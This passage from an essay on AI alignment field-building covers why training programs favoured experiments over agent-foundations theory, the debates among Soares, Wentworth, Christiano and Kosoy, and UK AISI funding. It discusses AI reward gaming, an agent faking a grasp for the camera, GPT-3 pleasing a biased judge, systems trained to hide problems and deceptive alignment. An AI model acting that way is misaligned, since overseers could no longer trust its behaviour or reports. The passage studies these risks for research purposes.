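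### Jobs, mentors and money

Soares estimated in July 2022 that three to six people were doing research of the kind that Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy did with MIRI's support. Six mentors with four scholars each would have taken 24 scholars, less than half of the winter 2022–23 MATS cohort and about a seventh of the number who took Ngo's course in the summer of 2021. Wentworth and a few others worked on agency outside this group, but there were too few mentors for a large program to be mostly agent foundations in the narrow sense, even if its organizers had wanted that.

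The shortage of mentors also tends to perpetuate itself, because courses with little theory produce few people who could later teach it. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a later dialogue among three people who wanted the subject to grow, describes many junior people who had read widely about alignment but had no mentor. The participants also knew of no good introduction they could send to academics explaining why basic research on agency might reduce the risks from AI. One proposal was a "reverse MATS", in which a newcomer who knows the alignment literature assists an established scientist in another field, and the two look for a connection between that field and alignment. Another was a course on agent foundations in the style of BlueDot Impact's.

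The shortage was mainly of people. Funders supported MIRI and theory-friendly programs such as PIBBSS and Refine between 2020 and 2022, so a lack of money probably did not keep theory out of the curriculum. Jobs better explain what the bootcamps taught, since Redwood could hire people directly from MLAB, whereas by June 2022 MIRI was hiring less than before.

A reading course depends much less on jobs or mentors. One facilitator can discuss *Embedded Agency* with a new group every round. The availability of jobs and mentors therefore explains MLAB and MATS better than it explains the changes to Ngo's reading list.

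### What beginners can practise

Quick feedback is a strong reason to fill a three-week bootcamp with code. A programmer who builds GPT-2 finds out within minutes whether the code works, while someone trying to define an agent may not know after months whether the definition is any good. Both Shlegeris and ARENA's organizers gave a version of this argument.

Ease of teaching explains why coding bootcamps looked as they did, but it explains much less about a reading course, where participants discuss a post on debate in much the same way as one on decision theory. Theory can also have exercises. Garrabrant's problems on fixed points have definite answers, as do textbook problems in logic and probability. Open problems give slow feedback, but machine learning has those too. At PIBBSS, projects on intelligent systems in general gained momentum more consistently than projects on the foundations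 of prosaic alignment. The most likely explanation for Ngo's list is his own judgement of which research would matter for systems trained by deep learning, though this is an inference from his notes.

Choosing material because it gives quick feedback can also steer people away from the key difficulties in alignment. Christiano, who favours prosaic alignment, thought that many alignment projects made no progress on these difficulties, partly because people gravitate to tractable research and are not picky about which problems it helps with. Researchers in most fields choose problems that are just within reach, but people chose alignment because it was important, and it may not be tractable.

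A commenter on *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* objected to demanding quick feedback or a clear path to impact from all research. Shannon, Darwin and Faraday spent years on open-ended exploration before they had a theory, and such demands might have stopped them. This is a fair warning, but the three are famous because they succeeded. Many other people presumably did the same and found nothing, so the examples are little help in deciding how often a newcomer should try it.

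### The argument that newcomers were studying the wrong problems

Soares wrote that most new people in alignment research ended up on work that seemed doomed to him, because even complete success would hardly touch the difficult part of the problem. His case has roughly four premises:

1. At some point an AI system's capabilities will generalize far beyond what it was trained on.
2. By default, its alignment will not generalize equally well, so safeguards that worked until then will probably fail.
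3. Experiments on weaker systems will give little advance evidence about which safeguards would survive.
4. Most newcomers study weaker systems, in ways that have little to do with this change.

If all four are true, a course that steers people towards experiments on current models sets most of them to work on the wrong problem. Soares supports the first two by analogy with human evolution. Genes made people capable of learning, but much of what people can now do comes from culture and textbooks. Natural selection also favoured having descendants, but people became intelligent enough to invent birth control. An AI system might similarly acquire abilities that did not come from gradient descent, and then pursue something it was not trained to pursue.

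Soares applies the argument to eliciting latent knowledge, the subject of one of the Alignment 201 electives, in which a second network is trained to report what a first has learned. If the first network's abilities suddenly grow, it may develop concepts that the reporter cannot translate, just as a method for reading an animal's visual cortex would be little use for following abstract mathematics. If the reporter's abilities grow just as quickly, people have to keep its reports truthful through the same change, which is the original problem. Soares admits that he may have misunderstood the proposals he criticizes, and most of the conversations in his post are imaginary.

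The fourth premise is his own impression, which he says may be unfair, and he allows exceptions. He endorses interpretability and thinks Wentworth's natural abstractions research addresses the right problem, though he doubts the research will succeed. He thinks alignment is "normally hard" rather than extraordinarily hard, and that very few people are trying to solve it.

Wentworth reaches a similar conclusion without needing a sudden jump in capabilities. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he starts from the usual method of engineering, which is to try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. If this works for alignment, he reasons, humanity probably survives anyway. People who want to improve the odds should therefore concentrate on cases where it fails. A sudden jump and deliberate deception are two familiar ways for it to fail, but he thinks there are simpler ones:

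- Developers may train a system to hide problems. If a manager pays programmers for fewer error messages, they may write software that fails silently. Wentworth thinks RLHF does the same, because it rewards whatever looks good to people, including mistakes that they systematically overlook.
- Nobody may ask the right question. A future language model might design a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, and the user might never ask whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb.
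- The harm may take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test would have had to last for decades to reveal the damage.

The first is an objection to RLHF itself, which Ngo's course taught as a core technique. Wentworth calls it "uniquely terrible" among alignment schemes because he knows of no other that makes problems less visible.

His claim about where to concentrate depends on how much research can achieve in each case. Suppose trial and error has a 70% chance of working for alignment, and humanity's chance of survival is 95% if it works and 20% if it doesn't. Research that made survival certain in the first case would add 0.7 × 5, or 3.5 percentage points, to the overall chance of survival. In the second case it would add 0.3 × 80, or 24 points. But if researchers can close only half the gap in the first case and a twentieth in the second,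 they gain 1.75 points in the first and 1.2 in the second. Most technical progress comes from trial and error, so it is reasonable to expect research without it to be slow.

Someone who accepts both arguments could still work on interpretability, which might reveal hidden problems, instead of agent foundations. Soares also expected that, at the rate of the previous decade, research like Garrabrant's and Kosoy's would take a century to help people understand minds well enough to align them. He thought fifty people might do better than a handful, because one of them could find an idea that leads to a solution of the whole problem. His post therefore supports training more theorists as a gamble on a neglected approach, which is close to the MATS organizers' argument for a portfolio.

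### The reply from prosaic alignment

Christiano had answered a similar argument three weeks before Soares's post, in a response to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin". Alignment 201 later assigned both "AGI Ruin" and Christiano's response in its first week. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn useful things from experiments and failures before then. He argues that researchers can build small models of alignment failures, set standards for interpretability that current methods do not meet, and study in advance whether a system behaves well only to deceive the people training it.

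He also rejects the assumption behind the first two premises, arguing that developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. They do not have to train a weak system and then hope its alignment survives a large jump in intelligence. He considers natural selection a weak analogy for this process and animal breeding a closer one, because breeders shape the outcome deliberately. He thinks people bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human abilities, though the method might fail far beyond it.

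Christiano states most of these disagreements without much argument. He concedes that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failures will not force them to solve it in time. He also expects people to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions. This supports a course like Ngo's, which combined arguments with experimental results, more than it supports a bootcamp that teaches only engineering.

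In *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, Kosoy argues for theory. She agrees that experiments can be valuable, but thinks they are most valuable to people who have a theory for interpreting and extrapolating the results. Deep learning has no such theory yet. Alignment researchers tend to model a network's generalization as that of an idealized learner that favours simple hypotheses. Kosoy points out that real networks can't work this way, because the simple versions of such a learner require too much computation, and that the model doesn't explain adversarial examples or grokking. A training method that looks safe under this model could therefore fail in practice.

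Kosoy's point is about extrapolating from experiments. A thousand successful tests on current models are good evidence about similar models in similar conditions, but applying the results to a much more capable system requires a reason to think that the relevant conditions will stay the same. A theory of learning could provide one. This argument supports theoretical work on trained networks, but only partly supports work on MIRI's older questions. Kosoy herself thinks that much of MIRI's research mistakenly treats general reasoning as if it were formal proof.

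In a comment on Kosoy's review, Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't think "paper solutions" would work either. He wanted humanity to stop this line of AI development and make people more intelligent before trying again. Organizers could fully accept his pessimism and still have no reason to teach more decision theory.

### Whether the older ideas were dropped or absorbed

In *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, Ngo (2022) tried to restate the case for AI risk without its abstract principles. He described a specific way of training an AGI, in which one network learns to predict text, images and other data, and to act on computers through reinforcement learning, with rewards from people and automated checks. He then asked how the network could come to pursue goals that nobody wanted at each stage of training.

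Several older ideas reappear under different names:

| Older idea | Ngo's version | Example from a trained system |
|---|---|---|
| A badly specified goal | The rewards match people's preferences imperfectly | An agent placed its claw between the camera and a ball, so that it appeared to be holding the ball |
| A learned optimizer | A policy that represents possible outcomes, values some of them and plans towards them | An agent that played Capture the Flag had neurons that responded to events such as the loss of its flag |
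| Instrumental convergence | Some goals help in many environments, so training rewards them again and again | DeepMind's agents learned to experiment and to use simple tools across a range of tasks |

The examples vary in strength. The claw is a clear case of the failure in question, but the neurons show only that the Capture the Flag agent represented the state of the game, which is much less than having a goal. Ngo thinks most existing policies mainly follow heuristics.

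Some of his other examples come from language models. He asked GPT-3 how it should answer a question about the first Moon landing if the reviewer scoring it was a conspiracy theorist. GPT-3 chose the answer that people never landed there, which shows that it could predict what a biased judge would reward. The example is not evidence of an intent to deceive, but it makes the worry about systems that learn to please their supervisors much easier to explain to a beginner.

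Ngo's paper thus largely absorbed the classical arguments and the work on learned optimization. In a footnote, he says that other researchers call such policies "mesa-optimizers" and that he avoids the term for simplicity. A newcomer who read only his paper would learn most of the conclusions of "Risks from Learned Optimization" but little of its vocabulary.

Ngo's argument does not depend on the mathematical problems MIRI studied, such as decision theory and logical uncertainty, so a reader could follow it without knowing about them. But he did not refute the case for studying them either. His argument relies on the difference between following heuristics and pursuing goals, and he admits that his definitions are imprecise. He hopes they will be enough to guide experiments, as vague definitions were in early physics and biology. Altair and other agent foundations researchers want to find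 a precise account of what it means for a system to have goals. Ngo himself gives the lack of formal frameworks as a major reason to expect alignment to be difficult.

### The place of theory in 2025 and 2026

MIRI has since moved away from technical research as its main activity. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the new focus on policy and outreach, agreeing that technical work was unlikely to keep up with AI capabilities, but wondered whether staff recruited for their technical knowledge could adapt.

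Governments now fund a good deal of theory. In the summer of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, a fund that began with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. For comparison, Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. By February 2026 the fund had grown to some £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, puts applications at over 800, so fewer than one in thirteen succeeded.

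The fund is open to both experiments and theory. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* lists game theory, cryptography, computational complexity, economics and cognitive science among its fields. It also reports that OpenAI contributed so that some research would stay useful even if today's leading methods stop working at larger scales. This is the same portfolio argument, made by a company whose main products are language models. Another British agency, ARIA, funds safety research based on category theory and on formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system meets a specification (ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the teams).

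Much of the theory that UK AISI wants is about trained networks. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, one of its research agendas, asks for a theory that could predict during training when a model is likely to develop harmful tendencies. One candidate is singular learning theory, which studies the flat directions that Wentworth's scholars had examined in their small networks. Near a trained network, consider all the settings of the weights that raise the loss by less than ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to

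ε^λ

where λ is the local learning coefficient. Take a network with only two weights. If the loss rises with the square of each, λ is 1, and making ε a hundred times smaller makes the region a hundred times smaller. If the second weight has no effect on the loss, λ is ½, and the region becomes only ten times smaller. A low coefficient therefore means that many settings work almost equally well. The agenda asks whether researchers could track this number and others like it to notice when a network switches to a different kind of solution.

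In the same agenda, UK AISI looks for better guarantees about debate. Some versions of debate come with a proof that the system will be honest in all but a small fraction of cases. If that fraction is one in a thousand, a system that makes a million decisions could get a thousand wrong, which might be unacceptable in medicine. UK AISI asks how to limit the damage in those cases. This work is mathematics about scalable oversight, so it does not fit neatly on either side of the old division between theory and prosaic alignment.

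Agent foundations is also a small part of the agenda. UK AISI cites two of Kosoy's proposals where it asks for guarantees about agents that could run on real hardware, rather than idealized learners. It also asks how to detect learned optimizers and whether particular phases of training produce them.

People who study agency have moved towards deep learning as well. One participant in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* wanted recruits who believed in theory but also accepted that large language models were here to stay, and found a lack of interest in deep learning concerning. A commenter thought the field should study agents for their own sake, much as climate scientists study the climate, and let others apply the results to AI.

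The new funding may not last. In February 2026 the British government promised a second round of the Alignment Project, but by August UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI still expected to offer other academic grants.
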